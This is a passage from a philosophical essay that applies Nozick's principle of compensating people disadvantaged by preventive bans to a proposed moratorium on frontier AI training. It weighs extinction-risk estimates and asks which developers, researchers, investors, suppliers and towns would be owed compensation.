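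The threat of catastrophe could justify a ban in a different way. Nozick left open whether people may violate rights to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and the milder view of rights that Warren describes allows it when the catastrophe is imminent. Such a ban would still override developers' rights, unlike self-defense, which overrides no right because the attacker had no right to attack. Sobel quotes Nozick's remark that overridden rights "leave a trace", and compensation is an obvious candidate for that trace. If a government banned AI training to avert a catastrophe and admitted that developers had violated nobody's rights, it might owe them full compensation, which is more than they could claim under the principle.

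### Counting the chambers

Whether self-defence is a plausible ground depends on how dangerous frontier AI is, and informed people's estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate above 10% for human extinction within a decade, according to *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026), though he also judged current models to be low-risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

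Other estimates are lower. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median for superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, was 0.38%. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the risk below 0.01%, lower than the risk of an asteroid wiping us out.

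The figures from 2022 and 2023 are old for this field. The superforecasters also gave AI about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI met that standard by then. They plainly underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve, and much of the danger depends on those capabilities, though this doesn't show that they were wrong about extinction.

Supporters of a moratorium would have to divide these totals among training runs to judge a single run. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 100 large runs has the same independent chance *q* of causing the catastrophe. The total risk is then 1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰, and a total of 10% makes *q* about one in 950.

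| Estimate | Total risk | Loaded chambers | Risk from one run in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Above 10% | More than 1 in 10 | More than 1 in 950 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,950 |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 3% | 1 in 33 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 1 in 260 | 1 in 26,000 |
| LeCun | Below 0.01% | Less than 1 in 10,000 | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |

Equal shares probably understate the risk from the most capable models and overstate it for the rest. But the risk has to be divided somehow, because training runs at the sizes developers have already reached can't each carry a 10% risk. Epoch AI had identified 33 very large models by the middle of 2025. If each had carried an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one would have caused the harm was about 97%.

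If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, building superintelligence would harm others rather than merely risk harming them, and nobody would owe anything for stopping it. On Hubinger's figure, a single training run would expose every living person to more than 100 times the risk of Nozick's 100,000-chamber gun. That risk makes self-defence a strong argument against the most advanced runs, and a weaker one against runs that would only produce models like the current ones. The survey of researchers and the AI specialists' forecast put the risk from one run between one in 3,300 and one in 1,950. Nozick never specified how grave a risk must be to cancel the debt, so his principle doesn't settle whether this one would.

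An American's risk of dying on the roads in a year is around one in 9,000, and on the superforecasters' figure, one run would add about a third of that. Few people would call it self-defence to stop something no more dangerous than that, so the prohibitors would have to pay for any disadvantage the ban caused. If LeCun is right, the risk may be too small to justify a ban. Developers would then have been wronged, however much the government paid them, though they might still have to obey. Roark distinguishes a just state, which has respected everyone's rights, from a legitimate one, which nobody may forcibly obstruct, and a state can be legitimate without being just.

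Even a one-in-26,000 risk of death, imposed on about eight billion people, comes to some 300,000 expected deaths. A utilitarian would add up the risk this way, but Nozick can't easily do so, because he held that a group has no rights beyond those its members hold individually. If one person facing that risk couldn't stop the run without compensating the developers, eight billion people together couldn't either. The number of people at risk matters to him only if it makes the outcome a catastrophe that could override the developers' rights, and in that case the developers may have a claim to compensation.

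A fixed limit would also have odd results. Sobel notes that if a small enough risk violates no right, a state could hold a lottery with a tiny chance of taking your organs. Near the limit, a trivial difference in risk would make a very large moral difference. If the limit were one in 1,000, a developer whose run carried a risk of one in 990 would get nothing, while a competitor at one in 1,010 could claim compensation for its whole disadvantage. Nozick didn't propose a payment that shrank as the risk grew, but it would avoid this jump and fit his picture of opposing forces better than his own rule does.

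### Banning what nobody can measure

Murray Rothbard, the economist who coined the term "anarcho-capitalism", would have rejected this exercise. In *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State* (Mises Daily), he argued that people can measure a risk only when the events are random, alike and repeated many times, as with a lottery or a roulette wheel. Human extinction could happen only once. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, and the spread of estimates in the table is some evidence for their view.

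Rothbard mainly feared what governments would do with the power to stop risky acts. Once people may use force against an act merely because it is risky, he wrote, "the sky is then the limit". A government could ban alcohol because drinkers commit more crimes and drive more carelessly, and compensate them with free grape juice. It could lock up a whole class of teenagers with a high crime rate until they grew older, and compensate them with playgrounds and healthy food. Rothbard would allow force only against someone directly committing an overt act of aggression. Warren adds that Nozick's agency may suppress methods just because it doesn't know enough about them. A government with that power could ban nearly any new technology, since at first nobody knows how dangerous it is.

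Warren suggests Nozick might reply that you can't be certain a robber's gun is loaded, or even real, so anyone who acts in self-defence is acting on a probability. Rothbard and Nozick would then disagree only about how much risk people must put up with. Warren rejects this reply because pointing a gun at someone is already aggression, while known robbers who meet for pizza aren't attacking anybody, even if the meeting makes a robbery more likely.

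Training an AI model differs considerably from both cases. A developer doesn't aim the model at anyone, so training it isn't aggression in the ordinary sense. But the robbers still have to decide to rob someone, whereas people fear that advanced AI will do great harm without any human deciding that it should. Nozick considered preventive restraint illegitimate if the feared wrong depends on decisions the person hasn't yet made, and more acceptable if something already set in motion may do the wrong by itself. This distinction would rule out locking up Rothbard's teenagers. It also makes a ban easier to defend if it is meant to keep AI systems from escaping control than if it is meant to keep criminals from misusing them.

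Rothbard's own rule has a serious problem. Someone who builds a large bomb in the basement of a block of flats, purely out of a love of chemistry, attacks nobody until it goes off, so the rule, read strictly, would make the neighbours wait until then to act. Rothbard is more convincing about fear. As Sobel argues, you may reasonably fear that nobody will rescue you if you fall down a well, but a libertarian can't conclude that other people violate your rights by leaving you there. Likewise, public alarm about AI doesn't prove that developers have violated anyone's rights.

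The best reply to Rothbard is that a government must compensate the people its ban disadvantages. Nozick expected this duty to be "a serious check" on preventive restraint, and thought that, together with the rule about decisions not yet made, it left little room for such restraint, if any. A government that bans something on thin evidence may still be making a mistake, but it has to pay for it. Grape juice would not adequately compensate someone whose living depended on a vineyard. The check is weaker when the ban doesn't disadvantage the people it stops, because the government can then act on a poor guess without owing them anything.

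We should also be strict about accepting self-defence as an excuse for not paying, because the prohibitors judge how large the danger is and save money if they judge it to be grave. If a frightening guess were enough to cancel the debt, nothing would check the prohibitors in the cases that worried Rothbard. Supporters of a moratorium could appeal to Nozick's test based on knowledge and ask developers to prove their models safe first. That may well justify the ban, but it doesn't show that the prohibitors owe nothing. When informed estimates of the danger run from below 0.01% to above 10%, the prohibitors haven't shown that they are acting in self-defence, so to avoid paying they will have to show that the developers they stop are not disadvantaged.

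## Disadvantage, and whether AI developers would suffer it

A moratorium would leave nearly every AI developer worse off, at least financially. Far fewer would be disadvantaged in Nozick's sense, which means being worse off than in the normal situation. How many would be depends on what counts as the normal situation.

If one number could describe a person's situation, the definition would be simple. Let *W* be where the person would be without the ban, *A* where they are after it, and *N* the normal situation. Their loss is *W* − *A*. For anyone who would have been at or above *N*, the disadvantage is *N* − *A* if *A* is below *N*, and zero otherwise. Setting *N* at 50, purely for illustration, gives these results:

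| Person | Without the ban | After the ban | Loss | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder who takes a salaried job | 500 | 80 | 420 | 0 |
| Driver who now needs taxis | 60 | 35 | 25 | 15 |
| Manufacturer with no other trade | 50 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

The founder loses far more than the other two combined but has no claim to compensation. The driver does have a claim, but the prohibitors only have to bring him back to 50.

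Whether a person is disadvantaged also depends on their wealth. Nozick wrote that a protective agency owes nothing to an independent who could buy its protection without becoming disadvantaged, and that a poorer one should get the difference between the price and what they can spare. Rabinowitz applies the same idea to a driver with epilepsy, whom a driving ban disadvantages only if he has to earn more money to pay for taxis. Two drivers with the same illness and the same taxi bills can therefore have different claims because one of them is rich. Warren also criticizes Nozick for compensating only people who are disadvantaged. The rich driver never agreed to stop driving either, and if only consent can excuse a boundary crossing, his wealth is irrelevant.

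### Unusual tastes and thwarted ambitions

Handfield infers from Nozick's treatment of the independents that disadvantage is an objective standard. He imagines an independent who loves the thrill of hunting down people who have wronged her. The agency forbids the hunt and offers her its ordinary protection, at a discount if necessary. Losing the hunt leaves her worse off, but on Nozick's view she is not disadvantaged. Handfield compares this kind of compensation to a market price, which doesn't depend on how attached the owner was to the item, though he leaves open whether the two are exactly the same.

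A researcher who has wanted since childhood to build a thinking machine is in much the same position as the hunter. The ban may ruin that ambition, but if the researcher still has a decent living and the ordinary freedoms, the prohibitors owe nothing for the disappointment.

An objective standard is easier to apply. Warren points out that Nozick needs a just price for boundary crossings that nobody agreed to, and that no market exchange can supply one. A government that had to make each developer exactly as happy as before would need to know how much each of them valued the work, and developers would have reason to exaggerate. It can find out much more easily whether they have jobs. But someone who receives an objective payment may reasonably think it inadequate. The political theorist David Miller made this complaint on behalf of independents who have good reason to think their own methods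 better than the agency's. A developer who sincerely believes that their next model would be safe could make the same complaint about an offer of retraining.

Handfield looks for a deeper reason to ignore personal tastes. If a debtor owes $100,000, it is just to make her hand over banknotes but not to enslave her until she has worked off the debt. He suggests this is partly because other money can replace the benefits of owning banknotes, while hardly anything can replace those of being free to move about. Where a right mostly brings replaceable benefits, an objective payment may be enough. Handfield admits he has no fully satisfactory answer to the hunter who says nothing can replace the hunt for her. His best reply is that we wouldn't excuse a debtor from paying because she had grown sentimental about her banknotes.

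By this test, a company's interest in training a model is highly replaceable because the company mainly wants the revenue, while a scientist's interest in pursuing a question is less replaceable. An objective standard can therefore treat developers differently, even apart from how much they earn.

Nozick also didn't make tastes irrelevant. His player with the 100,000-chamber gun might have a claim, despite his very strange taste. The baseline here is objective, since people normally enjoy something, but the player falls below it because of his own psychology. So a researcher who merely prefers AI to other work has no claim, but one who could enjoy nothing else might. There can't be many such researchers, and they would find it hard to prove that they could enjoy nothing else.

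### Normal compared with whom

Rabinowitz's main objection is that Nozick never said what the normal situation is. If it is the average level of well-being in a society, it will change whenever the population does. Suppose 1,000 people have an average income of $60,000, and a ban leaves a researcher with $55,000, which is $5,000 below normal. Then 250 people who earn $20,000 each move in, and the average falls to $52,000. The researcher is now above normal and loses the claim to compensation, though nothing in the researcher's life has changed. The same thing would happen if many rich people moved away.

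A fixed minimum, such as enough money for food, housing and transport, would avoid this problem. But Nozick denied that people have a general right to these things, so he would have to explain why the people a ban restricts are entitled to them.

Another possible test compares what people are free to do. In a footnote on preventive detention, Nozick considered whether being disadvantaged might mean being "hampered, as compared to others, with regard to certain activities". This suits the driver with epilepsy, since other people may drive. It works badly for a general ban, because if nobody may train a large model, an AI developer has the same freedom to train one as a baker. The test would also wrongly let a government escape its duty to compensate the driver by banning all cars.

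Nozick's examples best fit a mixture of the two ideas. His driver can no longer easily get around, his manufacturer can no longer earn a living, and his roulette player has nothing left to enjoy. Each loses the ability to do something that people in their society normally can, and has no adequate substitute. This standard is still vague, but clear enough to decide many cases.

It also treats rich and poor people differently, which Rabinowitz thought unfair. He compared rich and poor factory owners, and also described a case in which very poor people move into an area where a factory is already running. The risk frightens them, and they tell the owner to make the factory safer or close it. No safer method is affordable, so it closes. The owner is far worse off but gets no compensation, because someone with such business skills will find other work. Rabinowitz couldn't see how Nozick could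 give the owner any credit for being there first.

The case is troubling mainly because the newcomers chose to live near the danger. Most people whom frontier AI might endanger made no such choice, and were there before the companies. A rich AI company can still complain that a poorer one would get paid for giving up the same training run. But the prohibitors pay to keep people from ending up too badly off. They don't pay for the run itself, just as they don't pay the driver for the miles he would have driven. A rich company's owners can lose more before they end up that badly off.

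### Losing the most profitable option

Alphabet, Google's parent company, earns most of its revenue from advertising. Under a moratorium, it would keep its search engine, its other products and its existing AI models. Alphabet would therefore closely resemble Nozick's manufacturer who has other profitable processes.

Alphabet could argue that it needs better AI to defend its existing business. This would be a serious argument if the ban applied only to Alphabet, but a general moratorium would stop its competitors too. A better argument is that the moratorium would be unfair, because banks, film studios and supermarkets may all pursue their most profitable plans, while only AI developers have to settle for less profitable ones so that other people can be safer.

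Nozick considered this argument on page 83. He asked whether a manufacturer who has to give up his best option is especially disadvantaged if everyone else may pursue theirs, "which happen not to be dangerous", and answered "Clearly not."

Nozick gave no reason for measuring disadvantage against the normal situation rather than a person's best option, but there is a good one. Any ban that leaves people worse off takes away an option they preferred. If losing the best option were a disadvantage, the prohibitors would owe full compensation to everyone they stopped, and they would owe the most to whoever had found the most lucrative way to endanger others. In Nozick's account, the size of the loss doesn't matter as long as the person stays above the normal situation, so a company isn't disadvantaged merely because its second-best option is worth hundreds of billions of dollars less than its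 best. Anyone who finds this intolerable would have to reject the principle and argue for full compensation, since the principle clearly doesn't support that claim.

A laboratory that develops only AI has fewer other sources of income, but it may be able to keep selling its existing models. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides a growing supply of computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. In one scenario, learning how productive safety research is before going ahead with development reduces services by 13% over five years and leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. This plan is a form of pacing, so a long moratorium could reduce services more, and services are not the same as profit. Still, a business that loses about an eighth of its output over five years can normally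 keep operating.

A moratorium would also free some of the computing power used for research and training. Epoch AI estimates that this work takes up about half of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI could use some of the freed chips to serve customers, if enough customers wanted its existing models.

The laboratory's best case for payment is that its position would steadily worsen. In a proposal that Gan cites, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers halted. Customers could then buy equally good models elsewhere, and prices would probably fall. A laboratory that had borrowed heavily to prepare for its next model might go bankrupt. It could fairly blame the ban, without which it might have stayed ahead. But it is normal for a business to have several competitors with similar products. Bankruptcy is more serious,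 though it affects a company differently from the people who work there.

The laboratory's loss must also be measured against where it would realistically be without the ban. If developing AI at full speed carried a 75% risk of catastrophe, the laboratory's sales forecasts would have to be heavily discounted, and it might even be better off under the ban. A laboratory that thinks the danger is slight will reject this reasoning, but it is then disputing whether there should be a ban at all.

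### Companies and the people in them

When Ilya Sutskever and two co-founders started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, they announced that it would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. A start-up like this has no older models to sell and no advertising business, so a legal ban on frontier training would take away its only plan. Such a company is the closest thing in the AI industry to Nozick's manufacturer who can earn a living in only one way.

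The obvious reply is that the company chose to have only one plan. It could study smaller models, write other software, or close and return its remaining money. Nozick didn't say whether a disadvantage counts if it results from someone's own choice. Ignoring every such disadvantage would be harsh, because the driver may have chosen to live far from a bus route, and most people choose their trade. But if choices never matter, companies can create claims to compensation. The day before a ban, a large company could move its AI laboratory into a separate firm with no other business. The staff, the danger and the ultimate owners would be the same, but the ban would now leave a company with no way to earn money.

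This resembles Rabinowitz's case of the owner who sells factories to separate buyers. In both cases, a formal change alters what people may do or owe but leaves everyone's actual situation much the same. In the AI case, the mistake is to ask whether the company is disadvantaged.

Nozick's own views also suggest that only people can be disadvantaged. He wrote that "there are only individual people", with lives of their own, and no social entity that undergoes a sacrifice for its own good. If groups have no rights of their own, which Rabinowitz treats as one of Nozick's central commitments, a company can hold claims only on behalf of the people in it. A company also has no personal needs, such as getting to work or feeding a family. Its normal situation is hard to define too, since new companies often fail and nobody is obliged to keep them in business.

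Compensation for disadvantage should go to individuals rather than to their company. A company might object that the law lets it own property and go to court, and that a government that takes its land has to pay it. But that payment replaces an asset, and the owners can share it in proportion to what they hold. A disadvantage can't be shared this way, because it depends on each person's circumstances. Suppose a start-up with 60 employees closes, and all but three soon find comparable jobs. The government should pay those three. If it paid the company instead, most of the money would go to creditors and investors, whose claims are a separate matter.

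This approach misses one kind of loss. A team may be able to do work that its members could never do separately, and after the ban they may all have good jobs but no longer work together. None of them is below the normal situation, so none has a claim, although they have lost something valuable and may never get it back.

Founders also have to be assessed individually. One who was already rich has no claim. Another may have worked for years without a salary and put all their savings into the company, and could end up without a home. But many start-ups fail anyway. If the company would probably have failed within a year, the founder would soon have been in trouble even without the moratorium, so the prohibitors owe much less.

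### Researchers with other offers

A well-paid researcher with savings and several job offers seems to have no claim to compensation. Banks, drug companies and universities employ people who can write software and analyse data. A job there may pay half as much and still be well above the average. If Nozick's agency can ask a well-off independent to buy their own protection, the prohibitors can ask a well-off researcher to bear the cost of changing jobs.

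The argument for paying is that a career provides more than an income. A hospital might offer an office job at the same salary to a surgeon who may no longer operate because they carry a blood-borne virus. Many people would think that the surgeon has lost something important and that the hospital should at least help with retraining for another kind of medicine. Many skilled people can normally find work that uses their training, so even an objective standard of disadvantage might protect such work to some extent. This would support the researcher's claim if the ban closed off the whole field, but it gives little support if the researcher can still study smaller models or work on making existing ones safer.

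The scope of the ban therefore matters more than the researcher's salary. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause work only on models above its training threshold, so much of the field would remain open. MIRI's draft agreement would also outlaw some research, possibly for decades. Thousands of specialists might then look for work at once, and offers that one researcher could count on today might disappear. After ten years, their skills might be worth little even if the ban ended.

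Some well-paid researchers are also less secure than they look. An engineer on a work visa who loses a job may have only weeks to find another employer willing to sponsor them before they have to leave the country. A high salary doesn't solve this problem, but the government could solve it cheaply by extending the visa. Nozick allowed prohibitors to compensate people in kind when that costs less than paying them.

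### A way out of poverty

A programmer in a poor country may have a much stronger claim. Rabinowitz asked what Nozick would say about someone already below the normal situation who does the risky act to reach it, a question Nozick never answered. The ban may keep the programmer below the normal situation, though it doesn't put them there.

Suppose a programmer in Kenya earns $1,500 a year, and AI development would raise that to $6,000. Annual output per person is a little over $2,000 in Kenya and around $14,000 in the world as a whole, so take these as two possible values of *N*, with the Kenyan figure at $2,200. A ban leaves the programmer at $1,500. How large the disadvantage is depends on the comparison:

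- If only a fall from the programmer's present position counts, there is no disadvantage, because the ban takes away nothing the programmer already has.
- If the Kenyan average is normal, the disadvantage is $700, the gap between $1,500 and $2,200.
- If the world average is normal, the disadvantage is $4,500, because without the ban the programmer would have reached only $6,000.

It is hard to defend the view that a pause would owe nothing to developers who have not yet started. Nozick's manufacturer has a claim because the ban removes his only way to earn a living, and it would be strange if he lost that claim by applying for permission a week before opening the factory instead of a week after. Nozick also measured disadvantage against the normal situation, and never said that a person must already have been in that situation.

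The choice between a national and a world average is harder. A national average seems natural when a government restricts its own citizens. But if rich countries press poorer ones to accept a treaty, they can hardly insist on measuring a Kenyan programmer's loss only against other Kenyans. A world average would raise what they owed that programmer, but it would exclude nearly everyone in Silicon Valley from compensation, including many people who had lost their jobs. An unemployed Californian on $15,000 a year would count as above normal while being unable to pay rent. The comparison therefore has to account for the cost of living and for what people need in order to work and get around where they live.

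Prohibitors can also argue that AI is rarely anyone's only way out of poverty. Someone who can train models can usually write other software, and a ban on the largest training runs would leave plenty of AI work, such as adapting existing models to local languages. If that work paid nearly as well, there would be little to compensate. The claim to compensation is strong only if the ban eliminates jobs this person could realistically get. Very few such people would be training models above 10²⁵ operations, so the American bill's training threshold would hardly affect them directly, though a stricter treaty might.

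### Programmers and small clusters

MIRI's draft would cover clusters as small as 16 H100 chips. An H100 can in theory carry out about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. Sixteen of them would then take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, and about five years to reach 10²⁴, where training becomes illegal. In practice, the ban itself would prevent very little of their owner's training, and registration, inspections and limits on where the chips may be would be a larger burden.

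Having to register a computer wouldn't put most people below the normal situation. But Nozick thought that prohibitors should perhaps compensate people even for minor restrictions that don't disadvantage them, since this might be easy to do. His examples of preventive restraint include making someone report to an official once a week, which is similar to making a laboratory report its training runs. Free use of a monitored public computing centre could make up for much of the trouble.

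The limits on research are more serious because they could affect people who own no special equipment. A doctoral student might have to give up a thesis on more efficient training methods, and a programmer might have to stop publishing code. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defends strict limits on the grounds that the field has no reliable way to predict when AI will become dangerous. That may be a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the student can easily change topics or that a university will keep paying someone whose project has become illegal.

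These people have a better claim than large developers even under Nozick's earlier rule about common activities, because many people write and share software as an ordinary part of their work. But one student's research or one small cluster adds almost nothing to the total danger, so the government may need their consent to restrict it. The kind of agreement Nozick imagined for such cases would share out a limited number of permits, perhaps by lot and perhaps with a right to sell them. A student who didn't need much computing power could then sell a permit to someone who did, but a student writing a thesis on forbidden methods would still have to wait.

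The draft treaty's supporters would introduce it in stages, starting with the less burdensome measures. If the early stages restricted only the largest training runs, they would mostly affect companies whose owners and staff have other good options, and the prohibitors might owe very little. Later stages could reach students, small laboratories and programmers in poor countries. Each would lose far less money than a large developer, but many more of them could end up below the normal situation.

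## Investors, suppliers and others whose assets lose value

A moratorium that forbade developers to train larger models would still allow people to own shares in a developer, sell it chips or host its data centre. Many of these people would lose money, and some would lose more than the researchers whose work became illegal. As Nozick words it, his principle doesn't cover them, because it applies only to people whom a ban disadvantages by forbidding them to do something. If the driver with epilepsy has to sell his car, his mechanic loses a customer, but nothing in Nozick's text suggests that the neighbours owe the mechanic anything.

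### The investor's argument

An investor might argue like this:

1. I own shares in an AI developer.
2. The moratorium lowers the value of my shares.
3. People who impose a loss on someone for the sake of their own security must make it good.
4. So the people who impose the moratorium must make good my loss.

Nozick defined ownership as a right to decide what happens to a thing. Under a moratorium, investors still own their shares and can keep them, sell them, vote with them or bequeath them. Only the price falls, and the price depends on what other people will pay. Those people own their money and may spend it on something else, so a right to a particular price would require a right to their money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nozick's basic rights as negative, meaning that they rule out certain ways of treating a person but don't require anyone to do things for that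 person.

Share prices often change without anyone violating a right. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they opened the next day at $111.50. Existing shareholders sold about 23.6 million shares in the offering (Anthropic, 2026), so they missed out on roughly $674 million by selling a day early. Nobody wronged them, and if the price had dropped by a third instead, nobody would have wronged the buyers merely by offering less for their shares.

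An investor could cite Nozick's discussion of pollution, where he seems to protect market value. He suggested that airlines or airports should pay to soundproof houses near a runway, and then pay for any remaining loss in the houses' value. But the lower price is a way of measuring the damage done by noise that enters the houses, and a moratorium does nothing comparable to a share.

A pause would also not necessarily lower share prices. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the opening of the market when it announced on 30 November that it had delayed training its next model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This is weak evidence about a moratorium, because the delay was short and Anthropic chose it. The announcement may not have been news either, since EconoTimes had reported a similar delay eleven days earlier, based on the company's prospectus for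 share buyers (*Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). A legal ban lasting years would probably hurt share prices much more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, which is what many supporters of a moratorium most want to stop.

The investor's argument depends on the claim that people must compensate others for any loss they impose for their own security. That claim is far too broad. If drivers slow down to protect children, body shops repair fewer cars, but the drivers owe the shops nothing. The investor could reply that careful drivers don't use force, whereas a moratorium does. This is a fair reply, but the force is used against the developer. If the police take away a reckless lorry driver's licence, the shops he supplied may lose sales, but they have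 no claim against the people he might have run over.

### Owning part of the forbidden activity

A shareholder can answer that the shops don't own the lorry, whereas shareholders do own the company, and the law restricts how it uses its chips. Nozick can't easily dismiss this, because if groups have no rights of their own, a ban on a company is really a ban on the people in it, including its shareholders.

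One objection is that the decision to train a model was never the shareholders' to make. Under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing American companies make before they first sell shares to the public, an ordinary Class A share carries one vote, while a single share held by the co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A separate trust elects most of the board. The company must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Somebody who bought a few shares in November could not have made Anthropic train a model or stopped it from training one. But an owner who leaves a factory entirely to a manager also loses the use of it when the neighbours close it down, so a lack of control can't by itself defeat the shareholder's reply.

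Liability is more awkward for shareholders. If a model caused a catastrophe, Anthropic's shareholders would normally lose no more than they had invested, because the law treats the company's debts as separate from theirs. Anthropic also warned in its filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover such an incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If shareholders ask for compensation on the grounds that the training is their own activity, they should explain why it isn't also theirs when other people need compensation for the harm it causes. If they reply that limited liability is only a legal convenience, they have to accept more moral responsibility for the danger than shareholders usually do.

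Even if the reply succeeds, it only puts shareholders in the same position as developers, who can claim compensation for a disadvantage but not for every loss.

### Who could fall below the normal situation

People who would lose money indirectly differ in how closely they are connected to the forbidden activity and how badly off they could end up.

| Group | Would the ban forbid them anything? | Could they fall below the normal situation? |
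|---|---|---|
| Venture funds and their backers | Only as part-owners | Very unlikely |
| Founders with paper wealth | Yes, if they run a developer | Rarely |
| Pension savers | Only as part-owners | A few, if they own little else |
| Chip makers | Not under a ban on training alone | Some employees might |
| Data-centre builders | Only if the law also bans construction | Some workers and small contractors might |
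| Towns expecting tax revenue | No | Some residents might |

Venture funds expect many of the young companies they invest in to fail, and their backers are mostly institutions and wealthy people. If a backer is a pension scheme, ordinary people may bear some of the loss, but each usually loses very little. Founders can lose much more, but most would still be rich. A founder who had borrowed heavily against their shares could go bankrupt, though it is hard to see why people who seek safety through a pause should repay the loan.

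Most pension savers would also stay above the normal situation. If a retired teacher has $400,000 in savings, with a tenth of it in AI developers, and a moratorium halves the value of those shares, the teacher loses $20,000, or 5% of the total. Someone who had put everything into one of those companies could fall below the normal situation. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for small investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), and a few of them may have staked their retirement on it. If being a part-owner is enough for a claim to compensation, theirs is the best of any outside investor's, although they took a risk that any financial adviser would have warned them about.

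Suppliers own their contracts as well as their equipment, so what they can reasonably expect depends on the contracts' terms. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic has committed some $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. But PitchBook (2026) notes that either side can end Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic used that clause during a moratorium, SpaceX would lose income it had hoped for but had no right to. If Anthropic broke a longer contract, the supplier's claim would be against Anthropic.

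Under a ban on training, Nvidia could still sell chips to companies that run existing models. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict the people who make and own chips more directly, by having states track them. A training ban would also leave a builder free to finish a data centre, though nobody may want it, whereas Sanders's construction bill would order the builder to stop. That builder has a better case for compensation than an AI developer in one respect, because a half-finished building endangers nobody and the government is stopping it only because of what other people might do inside. An electrician who had moved across the country for the job might end up without work or savings.

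Towns are the hardest case. Suppose a town of 5,000 households borrows $30 million for roads and water mains, expecting to repay it with taxes from a data centre. If the centre never opens, the town still owes $6,000 per household. Some families could fall below the normal situation, though none of them bought shares or trained a model. Nozick's principle would still not compensate them, because the moratorium doesn't forbid them from doing anything.

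This result is uncomfortable because the people who can say that the ban falls on them are mostly rich, while most of those it might impoverish can't. A defender of Nozick can answer that the claims would otherwise never end, since the café beside the data centre would have one, and so would the café's landlord. A government may still decide to help the town, as it might after a car factory closes, but as aid rather than as payment of a debt that the ban created.

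### Reliance on existing law

Investors who accept this may look for an argument outside Nozick. The most natural one is that training large models was legal when they invested, and that people can't plan if governments change the rules later. Courts in the United States give some weight to investors' expectations in property cases, with good reason, since somebody who builds a factory can't move it when the law changes.

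A law that permits something today doesn't guarantee that it will always be permitted. If it did, governments could never raise a tax or tighten a safety standard without paying everyone who had expected them not to. Investors have a much stronger case for compensation if an official gave them a specific assurance, such as a ten-year licence to train models at a particular site. Without one, their reliance on the law is a better reason to give them notice than to pay them, since notice lets them limit their losses. For example, a builder with six months' notice can stop ordering steel.

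Reliance also justifies a smaller payment than investors might want. Suppose someone buys a share for $83 in reliance on the old law, hopes it will reach $300, and watches it fall to $60 after a ban. Reliance could justify paying the investor at most $23, the amount lost from the purchase price. It can't justify $240, the gap between $60 and the hoped-for $300, because the investor never had the other $217.

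### What investors had been told

Anyone who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 had plenty of notice that a slowdown was possible. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that campaigners had been calling for one for years. In September Amodei himself asked the industry to slow down, and the same month an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Semafor (2026), in *How do you price the end of the world?*, asked how the company's lawyers would word that in the offering documents.

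About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing cover risks, by Nolan's count. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company shared this concern. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic warned that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth. The directors' duties to people other than shareholders might also affect the value of Class A shares. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes a warning that the company's views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among the political risks.

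The amendment of 2 November added a more specific warning that Anthropic might "imminently" meet its safety policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In a further amendment on 10 November, the company stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Trading began nine days later. The newsletter The State of AI explains that a company makes such disclosures under legal liability, to people who are deciding whether to buy. That makes them much better notice than an open letter from campaigners.

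Mowshowitz thought that the October filing played down the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He also took it to mean that the company would slow down only alongside the rest of the industry. Anthropic's own delay a month later partly contradicted that. A buyer might therefore complain that the filing gave too little warning of a voluntary pause. But that complaint is against Anthropic, and it does little to support a claim over a law that slows the whole industry.

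Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, and Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes it as a binding promise to pause if the company's models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* disputes this, saying that the policy only implied a pause and let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers wouldn't match them. On either reading, an investor who read the policy in 2023 knew that development might stop. Those who bought before then had less warning, but many of them have made the largest gains. The argument that investors had notice is weakest when applied to savers whose pension funds bought the shares for them.

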